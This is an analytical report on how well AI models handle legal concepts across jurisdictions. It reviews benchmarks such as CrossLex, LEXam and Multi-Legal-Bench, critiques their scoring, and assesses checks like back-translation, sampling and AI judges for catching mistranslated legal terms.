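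The researchers put every question to each model ten times and graded the response that recurred most often in identical wording. Responses that a model repeated more often were less likely to contain an error. The rank correlation between repetition and the error rate was −0.89 across the three models, where −1 would mean that the error rate always fell as repetition rose. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was weaker (−0.60) and not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

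The study's main gap on concept mismatches is that its labels don't record where a wrong rule came from. A summary that described English tenancy law under the name of an Australian act would have received the same label as one that described a rule found in no country's law.

### Swiss law exams

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives newer models a broader test, with 7,537 questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, covering Swiss, European and international law. Of these, 2,841 require a written answer. The rest are multiple-choice questions, which the researchers built from lists of true and false statements. The model has to work out which statements are correct and choose the matching option, typically something like "i and iii".

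GPT-5 scored highest on the written questions, with 70.2 out of 100. Three language models marked each answer against the professor's model answer, and the lowest mark counted. In a sample of 50 answers, these marks were usually closer to the average of two legal experts' marks than the third expert's mark was.

Multiple-choice scores depend strongly on the number of options. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answered about 52% of the questions correctly with 16 options. In an experiment with older models that used the same statements and changed only the number of options, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 68.6% with four options to 35.6% with 32. A score of about 70% on a legal multiple-choice test therefore does not mean that the model gets 70% of the tested law right.

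*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports the newest scores, which are for the questions with four options. GPT-5.6 reached 80.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 64.2%. When Ovcharov hid the questions and showed the models only the options, both scored 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, because an option such as "i and iii" reveals nothing about the answer without the statements it refers to.

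Fan and colleagues found that models scored lower on specifically Swiss law than on international law, and lower in German than in English, which again suggests uneven knowledge. However, the English and German questions come from different exams, so differences in subject may explain part of the language gap. A wrong answer also does not show whether a model confused Swiss law with German law. A model would lose the mark for treating a Swiss *Konventionalstrafe* as if the German Commercial Code governed it, but it would also lose the mark for misreading the facts.

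### Court decisions that contain the answer

*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tests nine models on court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The tasks include naming the type of court, the form of the decision and the area of law. The correct answers come from the courts' own databases, so similar tasks can be set in several countries without hiring lawyers to label each document.

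Many decisions contain the answer in plain words. In the Dutch set, the models had to distinguish a court's judgment (*uitspraak*) from an advisory opinion (*conclusie*). A simple search for these words gave the right answer in 96% of cases, and all nine models scored above 99%. When Ovcharov masked the words, Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, close to chance for two equally common answers. Claude Sonnet 5 still scored 99.9%. Its score fell by more than one point on only one of the six masked tasks, where it fell by 4.2 points.

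Models did much worse when they had to predict the outcomes of French cases from facts that did not state the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, at 44.2%, while always choosing the most frequent outcome would give 32%. Most of the French decisions came from the Cour de cassation, which reviews how lower courts applied the law and does not decide the facts again, so the low scores do not show that French law is harder for models than Dutch law. Ovcharov warns that tasks with the same name can be legally different, which is a concept mismatch in the design of the test.

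An earlier version of the benchmark also marked correct answers as wrong. Its answer key omitted the accents from Czech words, so a model that wrote *usnesení* instead of *usneseni* received no credit. The published scores on the form of Czech decisions ranged from 0.3% to 74.8%. After the correction, the same models scored between 69.8% and 93.1%. The current version reads only the first line of each response, which lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score because it wrote several lines for 370 of the 666 Czech decisions.

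These tasks test whether models can classify documents. They do not test whether models can tell what a concept means or whether a rule from one country applies in another.

### One set of facts under three laws

*CrossLex*, published in August 2026, comes much closer to testing concept mismatches. It covers 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law under the laws of China, California and Germany. The researchers matched the issues by function rather than by name.

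In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China, the contract may be valid only if the guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need the legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards. The description of the purchase doesn't indicate a country.

The researchers wrote seven versions of the facts for each issue, which gave 385 groups of facts and, after checking, 6,149 questions. The questions take three forms:

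- **Single-jurisdiction task:** the question names one jurisdiction, and the model chooses the right conclusion.
- **Combination task:** each option contains one conclusion for each of the three jurisdictions, and the model chooses the option in which all three are right.
- **Matching task:** the model receives a pool of conclusions and assigns one to each jurisdiction. This measures jurisdiction binding.

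The wrong options are meant to be plausible. Some reverse the correct outcome, some state a rule too broadly, and some apply another jurisdiction's rule. The model must also cite legal sources for its conclusions.

Most of the leading models answered nearly every question correctly in the first two tasks. Their scores on the matching task varied widely.

| Model | Single jurisdiction | Combination | Matching: all three right | China | California | Germany |
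|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 89.9 | 94.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 78.0 | 88.1 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 42.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 |

All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give the share of correct matches for each jurisdiction in the matching task.

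A model has three chances to go wrong on each matching item, so some drop in accuracy is inevitable. At its single-jurisdiction error rates, Claude Opus 4.8 would get at least one of three separate questions wrong about 5% of the time, but it failed 13.1% of the matching items. For Qwen3.7-Max, the figures are 6.5% and 28.2%. Putting the three laws side by side therefore seems to cause errors the models did not make with one law at a time, although the larger pool of conclusions may also make the task harder.

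Gaps in knowledge do not fully explain the errors. Qwen3.7-Max correctly answered all of the single-jurisdiction questions on Chinese law and 93.5% of those on German law. In the matching task, however, it was wrong about China four times as often as about Germany, the opposite of what its single-jurisdiction results would suggest.

The score also counts all mismatches equally, whatever their legal effect. The Chinese and German conclusions about the 16-year-old are so similar that a parent would notice little difference if a chatbot swapped them. Swapping the German and Californian conclusions would be more serious, because the chatbot would wrongly tell a German parent that the contract stands until the child cancels it. However, the researchers wrote some of the facts to produce different outcomes in the three jurisdictions, which makes harmless swaps less likely.

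### Correct answers with the wrong sources

A lawyer who receives a correct conclusion still needs to know which provision supports it. *Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI* gives a theoretical reason to test an AI system's legal argument separately from its conclusion. A score based only on the conclusion doesn't show whether the argument relied on an outdated rule or would fail in the jurisdiction concerned.

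*CrossLex* combines both requirements in a score called Grounded Joint:

GJ = (1/N) · Σ cₙ · F1ₙ

N is the number of questions, and cₙ is 1 if the answer to question n is right and 0 if it is wrong. F1ₙ compares the model's citations with the list of accepted sources. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose a model answers four questions:

| Question | Answer | Citations | F1 | Contribution to GJ |
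|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | both accepted sources | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | right | one accepted source of two, plus one other | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | right | none of the accepted sources | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | both accepted sources | 1 | 0 |

Three of the four answers are right, so accuracy is 75%. The average F1 is 62.5%. Grounded Joint is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 37.5%, because a good citation scores zero if the answer is wrong.

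On single-jurisdiction questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 100% accuracy but a Grounded Joint score of 46.1%, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average over the three tasks, 52.1%. Even the best model often reached the right conclusion without citing the full set of accepted sources.

The score measures agreement with a particular list of sources, so it does not show that half of the citations were false. A model loses points if it cites only one of two accepted sources or adds a relevant provision that is not on the list. A Californian rule, for example, may appear both in a statute and in the cases that interpret it, and a lawyer might accept either. The percentages also do not separate incomplete citations from irrelevant ones.

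### Retrieval and fine-tuning

*CrossLex* also tested whether retrieving legal sources for the models would help. The software first identified the jurisdiction, then searched a collection of that jurisdiction's sources using BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Retrieval improved the choice of answers in some settings but raised Grounded Joint only a little. *CrossLex* concludes that retrieval alone is not enough, because the model must still connect each source with the right conclusion.

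That conclusion applies to this search method, and a better one might help more. BM25 depends on shared words, and the facts in the benchmark deliberately avoid legal terms that point to one country. A description of a teenager buying an online membership shares few words with a provision on the legal capacity of minors. If the search fetches the wrong provision, the result is weak evidence of what the model would do with the right one. The mixed results also resemble those for privacy law, where retrieved material helped models with HIPAA but made them less accurate on the GDPR.

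Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on examples of a task, had a larger effect. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Smaller models trained on the benchmark's questions produced much better citations and clearly higher Grounded Joint scores, while their answers stayed accurate. Some matched or outperformed much larger commercial models, particularly on citations.

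However, these models had an advantage because the researchers did not separate the training and test data by legal issue. They put 70% of the data into the training set and 20% into the test set, and kept all questions about the same group of facts in the same set. But each issue had seven groups of facts, so a model could learn from the training questions which sources apply to contracts with minors and then cite them for another teenager in the test. Learning this is useful for a company whose questions often raise the same issues. To find out whether the training teaches models to distinguish legal systems in general, the researchers would have to test them on issues missing from the training data.

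### Why the first two tasks may be too easy

The researchers used the language model Qwen3.6-Plus to write the questions. They then gave each question to GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and kept it only if all three gave the same answer and their citations fitted the accepted sources. Two legally trained reviewers checked every question that passed.

This procedure removes ambiguous questions, but it also removes questions on which good models disagree. A difficult question about German law that GPT-5.5 got right and Gemini 3 Pro got wrong would have been left out of the test. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are direct successors of two of the models used for the filtering, so their scores of 99.6% and 100% on single-jurisdiction questions are unsurprising, and are not estimates of how often these models are right about Chinese, Californian or German law in practice.

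Another weakness of the combination task is that a high score does not show that a model can apply all three laws. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, answered only 61.0% of the single-jurisdiction questions on German law correctly, but it chose the right combination of all three conclusions in 90.7% of cases. It cannot have worked out the German conclusion each time. More likely, it identified the Chinese or Californian conclusion and ruled out the options that did not contain it.

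A model may even choose the right answer without using the facts. Ovcharov tested this on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. Each answer option is a complete statement of law. After he removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone, GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of the rest correctly without seeing the question, about twice the rate expected from guessing. He found no evidence that GPT-5.6 had memorised the exam, and he attributes the result to the correct options reading more like real law.

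The options in *CrossLex* are also statements of law, so they could give similar clues. *CrossLex* tries to prevent this by basing wrong options on real legal confusions, but it reports no scores with the facts hidden. Such a test would take little effort and would help to show how much of the near-perfect performance comes from applying law to facts.

### Legal confusion or a problem with the answer format

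On the matching task, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about half as high as Claude Opus 4.8. *CrossLex* attributes low matching scores to a "binding gap", in which models find plausible conclusions but attach them to the wrong jurisdictions. It does not discuss why these two models did much worse on this task than models that scored no higher on the first two.

At these percentages, GPT-5.6 would make 144.9 correct matches (47.6 + 46.6 + 50.7) per 100 matching items. The 43.7 items it got completely right account for 131.1 of these, at three matches each. The 56.3 items it failed account for the other 13.8, or about 0.2 per item.

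A similar calculation gives GPT-5.6 an average citation F1 of about 5% on the items it failed. Its average over all items was 18.7, and its Grounded Joint score shows that correctly answered items contributed 16.0 of that. The remaining 2.7 is spread over the 56.3% of items it failed. The table applies both calculations to several models, assuming that all the published percentages refer to the same items.

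| Model | Items failed (%) | Correct matches per failed item, out of three | Citation F1 on correct items (%) | Citation F1 on failed items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.1 | 1.7 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 28.2 | 1.7 | 48 | 48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.3 | 1.6 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.4 | 1.4 | 29 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 | 56.3 | 0.2 | 37 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5 | 0.2 | 53 | 5 |

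The first four models usually got part of a failed item right, and their citations were almost as good as on the items they answered correctly. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually got nothing right when they failed, and they cited almost none of the accepted sources. Their failures don't look like ordinary legal confusion, because a model that swapped the German and Chinese conclusions would still be right about California. Even assigning the three correct conclusions at random would average 0.6 correct matches per failed item.

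How the researchers selected the questions makes legal confusion even less likely. A matching item could enter the benchmark only if GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on its answer. It would be strange if more than half of these items were too hard for their successors. General legal ability doesn't explain the gap either. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard for a large set of English-language legal tasks, put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 87.4% in October, with GPT-5.6 and the newer Claude Opus 5 both at 87.0%.

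The most likely explanation is that many responses from GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were missing, cut off or in a form the scoring software could not read. This could only be confirmed by checking the raw responses. The correction to the Czech scores in *Multi-Legal-Bench* shows how large such an effect can be.

If every item with no correct match was unreadable, GPT-5.6 would have got all three jurisdictions right in 76% to 86% of the readable items, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 78% to 88%. Both models would then be close to Claude, or at least ahead of Qwen3.7-Max. These hypothetical ranges are not corrected scores, but they show why the published 43.7% and 40.5% are a weak basis for choosing between models. A company whose own software expects answers in a fixed format should still take such failures seriously, whatever their cause.

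Claude's errors are better evidence of a legal problem, though not necessarily of confusion between countries. Claude averaged 1.7 correct matches in the items it failed, so in at least two thirds of them it got only one jurisdiction wrong. Swapping two jurisdictions' conclusions would have made two matches wrong, so in these items Claude must have either chosen a conclusion that was wrong for all three jurisdictions or used one jurisdiction's conclusion twice. Only the second error would be a failure to keep the laws apart, and the published scores do not distinguish between the two.

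*CrossLex* has no results for newer models such as Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which led the LegalBench table in October with scores of 88.6% and 88.3%. Their lead of one or two points on LegalBench does not predict how they would do on the matching task.

### Whether models lack the necessary data

Krallmann argues that models make cross-border errors because, although they have learned from large amounts of legal text, they have no explicit record of where concepts from different jurisdictions overlap and where they lead to different results. A model therefore fills the gap with the most plausible approximation, and retrieval does not help if the retrieved documents don't contain the comparison.

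Some of the evidence supports him. The errors about tenancy law in New South Wales are consistent with a shortage of text about smaller jurisdictions. In *CrossLex*, retrieval helped only to a limited extent and fine-tuning helped more, which also fits his argument because the training questions paired each jurisdiction's conclusions with its sources. His company, TransLegal, develops the kind of comparative data that it recommends in Artificial Lawyer's *Multilingual Legal AI Requires Data, Not Just Better Models* (2026).

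Claude matched all three conclusions in 86.9% of items without any training on the benchmark, which counts against the stronger version of the claim. A model that has learned the German rule and the Californian rule can compare them when it answers, without a ready-made comparison. Such a comparison would probably help most with small jurisdictions and unsettled points, for which training data contains few reliable texts.

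The size of the problem is also uncertain. Krallmann (2026), in *When Legal AI Sounds Right But Fails Across Borders*, writes that inaccuracy "intensifies by orders of magnitude" in a cross-border context. Claude's error rate rose about eightfold, from 1.7% on single questions to 13.1% on matching, partly because it had to get three matches right. GPT-5.6's error rate rose more than a hundredfold, but that comparison depends on the responses that were probably unreadable.

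Missing data and poor binding also need different remedies. If a model hasn't learned a provision of New South Wales law, its developer can add the provision to the training data or have the model retrieve it. If the model has learned the provision but attributes it to England, adding more text about either jurisdiction may not be enough. The *CrossLex* scores suggest that poor binding occurs even where models have learned the law well, but they cover only three large jurisdictions. In smaller jurisdictions such as Austria or Luxembourg, a model might have both problems.

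### Indemnity and consequential loss

None of these tests reports results for indemnities or exclusions of consequential loss. Curran and colleagues used problems that private individuals had posted online, mostly about homes, jobs and families. *LEXam* groups its results by broad areas such as private and public law. *Multi-Legal-Bench* tests models on classifying court decisions. *CrossLex* gives separate results for contract law, but only as a whole, and it does not cover England or France.

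Good results on contract law in general would not show that a model can handle an indemnity or an exclusion of "consequential loss". The rule on contracts with minors has a fairly definite answer in all three jurisdictions that *CrossLex* covers, but "consequential loss" has no settled meaning in French or German law, and the effect of an English indemnity depends mostly on its wording. *CrossLex* accepted only questions with exactly one defensible answer, so it would probably have had to reject a realistic French-law question about an exclusion that leaves the term undefined. A model given such a question should recognise that several outcomes are possible and ask for the negotiation history.

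A direct test could use the defective machine and its losses of 1,000,000 euros. The model would receive the same English clause three times, under English, French and German governing law, and be asked how much the buyer can recover, on what assumptions and under which provision. Where the law is unsettled, the marker would accept a range and deduct points for a confident single figure. If the model applied *Hadley v Baxendale* to the seller's standard terms under German law, the marker could detect the mismatch from its answer of 500,000 euros, even if every citation was genuine.

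## Checks that can and cannot detect a mismatch

A company that uses AI to translate or review a contract needs to find the mismatches in that document, and a benchmark score can't locate them. The five inexpensive checks in the table each catch real errors, but none compares the legal effects of two concepts.

| Check | What goes in | What it can reveal | Mismatch that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
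| Back-translation | The translation, which software turns back into the original language | Omissions, changed numbers, lost negations | A familiar pair of terms that translates cleanly both ways |
| Repeated sampling | The same clause or question, several times | Points on which the model's answers vary | One that the model produces every time |
| Second model as judge | The original and the translation, or a question and its answer | Errors that the second model recognises | One that both models have learned |
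| Term database | A term and its translation | Unofficial or inconsistent terms | An official pair with different legal effects |
| Citation check | A cited provision and its official text | Invented, repealed or misdescribed provisions | A genuine provision from the wrong country, or one with an exception elsewhere |

### Back-translation

Back-translation appeals to people who can't read the target language, because they only have to compare two texts in their own. Suppose a sale contract under English law goes into French and back (a constructed example, not the output of a particular system):

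- **Original:** The seller is not liable for consequential loss.
- **French:** *Le vendeur n'est pas responsable du dommage indirect.*
- **Back-translation:** The seller is not liable for indirect loss.

An English lawyer will see no fault, because "indirect loss" and "consequential loss" mean the same thing in English exclusion clauses. If the software chooses "consequential loss" when it translates the clause back into English, the two English versions will be identical. But a French lawyer who applies article 1231-4 will read the clause as excluding only losses the buyer could never have claimed. In the example of the defective machine, the buyer could recover 500,000 euros under one reading and 1,000,000 euros under the other.

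Back-translation shows only that the two terms are likely translations of each other, which can be true of a misleading pair. A reader might even reject a better translation that spelled out the English meaning in French, because its back-translation would contain a long phrase about special circumstances known to both parties.

Back-translation does help with other errors. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 information, some with planted errors, were safe to share. Participants made better decisions after seeing a back-translation, or a table of questions about the text answered once from the original and once from the back-translation. For the clause above, though, such a table would show "consequential loss" beside "indirect loss", and an English reader would accept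 the match.

*AskQE* also found that 87% to 90% of planted errors were still identifiable after back-translation, although GPT-4 made that judgment rather than a person. However, *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) found that back-translation feedback made people translating from English into Czech and Estonian more confident in their translations but did not improve the translations.

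Scoring a round-trip translation automatically is less reliable than reading it. In *IndicDBBench* (2026), which contains database questions in Indian languages, such scores were no better than chance at finding 1,380 failures that simple rules had identified, partly because text that the system had left in English came back perfectly. The scores mostly reflected how predictable the text was. Standard contract wording is also predictable, so it would probably score well even with a misleading term in it.

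Training translation software on a company's own documents can make back-translation worse at revealing errors. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted 5,332 errors in translated farm machinery manuals in 24 languages, for example by weakening "must" to "should". A small language model then translated the text back into English. The back-translations showed 94% of the weakened obligations before the model was trained on the manufacturer's other manuals, but only 30% afterward. In one case, the altered Estonian text said that used oil "should" be collected, and the trained model translated this as "must".

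The model had learned what such manuals usually say. Its translations hid more than 70% of the weakened obligations in sentences close to its training text, and 37% to 49% in new sentences. Its score on a standard translation metric rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so a buyer comparing scores would have preferred the less safe version. The experiment used one small model and one manufacturer, but law firms also reuse wording heavily and could have the same problem.

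### Repeated sampling

Asking a model the same question several times can show where it is unreliable. In the test on Los Angeles, London and Sydney, the answers that models repeated more often were less likely to be wrong, but a model can also repeat an answer that contains a mismatch.

Suppose a model translating the insurance policy that covers larceny gives *hurto* a probability of 0.8 and the correct *hurto o robo* 0.2. A single translation sampled from these probabilities will be wrong 80% of the time. If the company samples nine and keeps the most common one, the result will be wrong 98% of the time, because voting makes the more probable translation even more likely to be chosen.

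A check that compares nine translations of the same text would do better to look for any disagreement, since one differing translation is enough reason to ask a reviewer. If the model gives the correct phrase, *hurto o robo*, a probability of 0.2, the chance that at least one of the nine translations contains it is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. If the probability were only 0.01, that chance would fall to 9%.

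*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) found that repeated sampling in one language soon stops adding useful information. When a small model judged answers to causal-reasoning questions, a majority vote raised its accuracy only from 58.6% to 59.0%. Asking the same question in several languages produced more varied verdicts, and the chance that at least one was right kept rising with the number of languages. But a simple vote across languages lowered accuracy to 49.0%.

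Changing the language of a legal question can also change which country's law the model applies, so the answers may disagree only because they describe different laws. Each version of the question therefore has to name the governing law.

### A second model as judge

A company can also give the original clause and its translation to a second model and ask whether they match. Two models that have learned from similar text may both accept the same misleading translation, so their agreement is weak evidence that the translation is correct. *CrossLex* therefore had two legally trained reviewers check every question on which its three models had agreed, including whether each rule belonged to the right legal system.

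Oksanen also tested a direct check of this kind. After training on planted errors, the small model compared the English text with each translation and found 91% of the errors in the test, up from 19% before training. It was much less useful on real translations. Of 20 alerts on unaltered Finnish text, 19 were false, mostly because Finnish expresses obligations and negations differently. It also missed every case where "Nm", a unit of torque, had become "N", a kind of change missing from its training. A checker trained to find altered words would probably not flag *dommage indirect*, since those words have not been altered.

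The judge's verdict may also depend on the language. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five models correct answers to various tasks in a total of 25 languages and asked whether the answers were correct. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged only about 0.3 across languages.

This figure overstates how erratic the judges were. Kappa can be low even when verdicts mostly agree if nearly all of them are the same, as they should be when every answer is correct. On one set of reading questions, GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.14 but accepted 97.7% of the answers, which implies that its verdicts in two languages differed only about 4% of the time. The same calculation gives about 20% for GPT-4o on maths questions, which is high for a safeguard.

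The evidence on newer judges is harder to interpret. Fu and Lu report a kappa of 0.29 for GPT-4.1 on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, on which it was 94.6% accurate. If both figures were calculated from the same verdicts, kappa would have to be at least 0.78. Even high consistency would not show that a judge is correct, because it can give the same wrong verdict in every language.

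Researchers often don't check their AI judges against people. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers and found that in 8 of them, researchers neither compared the judge with human ratings or known answers nor tested its consistency. Fifteen papers used judges from a single model family. In some papers, researchers checked the judge only in English and then used it in other languages.

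Comparisons with legal experts have had mixed results:

- **Court judgments:** in *AppellateGen* (2026), an AI judge and four legal experts assessed the same 50 cases. The correlation between their scores was 0.77 for the verdict, 0.63 for the application of the law and 0.45 for the facts.
- **A Polish qualifying exam:** *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that AI grades diverged substantially from those of the examining committee.
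- **Legal questions in Bengali:** in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), an AI judge ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first on 50 questions, while lawyers ranked it second. Both put Llama 3 70B last.

SwiLTra-Judge, which scores Swiss legal translations, also agreed only moderately with experts. None of these comparisons measured whether an automated judge detects that a correct term has a different legal effect in another country.

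AI models seem better at ranking lists of legal terms by quality than at deciding whether a list is good enough. Meng, Liu and colleagues (*Building from Scratch*, 2025) had three models grade the same list of Chinese, Japanese and English legal terms. The grades were 89.75, 88.65 and 63.05 out of 100, so with a pass mark of 80, two models would have passed the list and the third would have failed it. Yet across nine such lists, each model's overall scores correlated strongly with the average scores of five human experts (0.82 to 0.88).

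### Term databases and cited provisions

A term database can correct a model that uses a common term instead of the official one. IATE, the European Union's database, is one of the largest, with 935,000 entries in 26 languages according to Meng and colleagues. TERMIUM Plus is the Canadian government's database, and bistro covers the legal German of South Tyrol. Even a term that a database confirms as official can mislead, as *Besitzer* could mislead the Munich buyer about the rented flat in Bolzano.

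A terminology entry would help more if it named the legal system, gave a definition and stated the date of the law it describes. Meng and colleagues cite research showing that many Arabic legal dictionaries are simple lists of terms that often lack definitions or don't clearly distinguish jurisdictions. Coverage is also uneven. IATE, for example, has far more terms in English than in Latvian, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the law lacks the concept.

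Checking a cited provision against its official text exposes an invented article, an outdated number or a summary that contradicts the text. This is worth doing, since most of the wrong citations in the three-city test named real laws. But if a model cites article 1231-4 for a contract under English law, its answer will be wrong even though the text supports everything the model says about *dommage indirect*.

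The reviewer therefore also has to ask whether the provision belongs to the governing law and whether another provision limits it, as the German Commercial Code limits the Civil Code's rule on excessive penalties.

### Mapping terms and provisions between languages

Better databases could make some of these checks more useful. Meng and colleagues built one with 18,845 entries from 35 Chinese statutes and their English and Japanese translations. Software split the texts into 5,172 articles and matched the three versions. Language models then extracted the terms and merged variants, while translators and legal experts reviewed the work.

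Expert review matters here because Chinese and Japanese share many characters whose legal meanings sometimes differ. The Japanese *tokkyo* means a patent, while the Chinese word written with the corresponding characters, *texu*, means a special authorisation. Models also invented terms that were not in the text, at rates from 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one statute to 7.0% for GPT-4.1 on another. However, the experiments did not compare the database with and without expert review, so they don't show how many errors the experts removed.

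The human ratings also have limits. The five experts' individual scores agreed poorly in absolute terms, with coefficients between 0.02 and 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. More importantly, all 35 statutes are Chinese, so a Japanese term in the database stands for a Chinese rule. The experts rated qualities such as completeness and translation quality, but nobody tested what a Japanese lawyer would conclude from the term.

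Nakamura (2026), in *Bridging National and International Legal Data*, compares different countries' laws directly. The system converts each article of the Japanese, Korean and French civil codes into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each Japanese article, it retrieves the closest Korean and French ones, and a second model scores each pair. The published network has 3,545 links between 2,000 provisions. (The counts don't fit together. The paper lists 232 Japanese provisions with at most six links each, which would allow only 1,392.)

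The links are candidates for experts to examine, and Nakamura has not yet measured how many are correct. Earlier experiments he describes suggest that the task is hard. Matching Japan's Electricity Business Act with its Gas Business Act achieved an F1 score of 0.768, while matching the family law of the Japanese and German civil codes achieved 0.348. The two Japanese acts are unusually alike, so the difference in jurisdiction explains only part of the gap.

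Even a correct link is weak evidence that two provisions have the same legal effect. Nakamura required a similarity score of at least 0.95 for Korean provisions but only 0.80 for French ones, so that both countries would have a comparable number of links. Those thresholds make the network easier to read, but they don't measure how similar the results would be in court. The system could help someone find a foreign provision to compare next.

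### A test of legal consequences

To detect a concept mismatch, a reviewer has to compare what happens under each concept. The five features of a legal concept provide a way to do this:

1. **Name the laws.** Identify the governing law and the law that the reader of the translation is likely to apply.
2. **Fill in the features.** For the source and target concepts, write down the trigger, conditions, scope, consequences and any power to adjust the result. Use statutes and court decisions that apply at the relevant date, and mark unsettled points as unsettled.
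3. **Apply both concepts to the same facts.** Write at least one set of facts for each feature that differs.
4. **Compare the results.** Note who owes what, and when.
5. **Send differences to a lawyer.** Include the unsettled points and the sources.

An AI system can prepare much of this. It should probably work on each law separately, since the models in *CrossLex* made more errors when they had to match conclusions to three jurisdictions at once. It also needs the primary sources, because a model that fills in the table from its training may give both concepts the same features and find no difference.

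### An indemnity for building works

Suppose a building contract under English law contains this clause: "The Contractor shall indemnify the Employer against all losses arising out of injury to any person caused by the Works." The employer is the client who ordered the works. The French version translates "indemnify" as *indemniser*, "to compensate", which a French reader may take to mean ordinary damages for breach of contract.

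| Feature | English indemnity in this clause | French damages for breach |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The works injure someone, and the employer suffers a loss | The contractor fails to perform an obligation or performs it late |
| Conditions | No breach necessary | Prior notice, unless the failure is definitive; no *force majeure* |
| Scope | All losses arising out of the injury; unsettled whether this includes unforeseeable loss | Direct loss that was foreseeable, or any direct loss after gross or wilful fault |
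| Consequences | Payment of the employer's loss | Payment of damages |
| Power to adjust | No general power to change the amount | No general power to change the amount |

The French column is based on articles 1231 to 1231-4 of the Civil Code, and the English column on the wording of the clause and cases such as *The Eurus*.

Suppose a board falls from the scaffolding and injures a passer-by, who has a valid claim against the employer for 80,000 euros. The employer pays the claim and seeks reimbursement from the contractor. In the third case below, the employer also loses a sponsorship worth 40,000 euros, which nobody could have foreseen. The contractor is not guilty of gross or wilful fault.

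| Facts | English indemnity (euros) | French damages (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor had broken a promise to secure the board | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| The contractor had kept all its promises | 80,000 | 0 |
| The contractor had broken the promise, and the employer also lost the sponsorship | 80,000 or 120,000 | 80,000 |

A reviewer who tried only the first set of facts would have found no mismatch. The second set shows that the French reader could wrongly write off the whole claim. In the third, the English result depends on how a court reads "all losses", so the reviewer should report both figures.

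The lawyer then has to decide whether the French text needs different words, such as *garantir et tenir indemne*. The French column gives one likely reading of *indemniser*, but a French court could also read the sentence as a promise that applies even without a breach. The test is still useful if it brings that question to someone who can answer it.

The procedure can fail if a reviewer overlooks an exception, relies on an old decision or chooses facts that lead to the same result under both laws. Meng and colleagues studied the mapping of terms, Nakamura studied the search for similar provisions, and *CrossLex* studied the application of several laws to the same facts. None measured the whole procedure, so its detection rate is unknown.

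### How many clauses a lawyer would have to review

Even a fairly accurate check can produce more false alarms than real findings, because most clauses contain no mismatch. Suppose a contract has 400 clauses, of which 20 contain one. The check detects 80% of the mismatches and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other clauses. With these invented figures:

- real findings: 20 × 0.8 = 16
- false alarms: 380 × 0.1 = 38
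- clauses for the lawyer: 16 + 38 = 54
- missed mismatches: 20 − 16 = 4

The lawyer reads 54 clauses instead of 400, and about 30% of those 54 contain a real mismatch. If the false-alarm rate fell to 3%, the lawyer would read only about 27 clauses, but the check would still miss four mismatches. If the contract had only four mismatches, the original check would flag about 43 clauses, and about three of those would contain a real mismatch.

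*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports measured rates for English translations of texts in Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The 3,000 test passages were chosen to include many risky ones. Reviewing the 20% with the worst back-translation scores would have found 67.1% of the major errors, and 23.2% of the reviewed passages would have contained a major error. These rates are not far from the invented ones, but they concern translation errors in general.

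Adding a second check may help less than expected. In the Pali test, a score that did not use back-translation found 71.0% of the major errors, but back-translation had also found most of these. Together, the two methods found 158 of about 207 errors, or 76%. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 90%. Legal checks that compare only wording are likely to overlap in the same way, since a familiar but misleading pair of terms can pass all of them.

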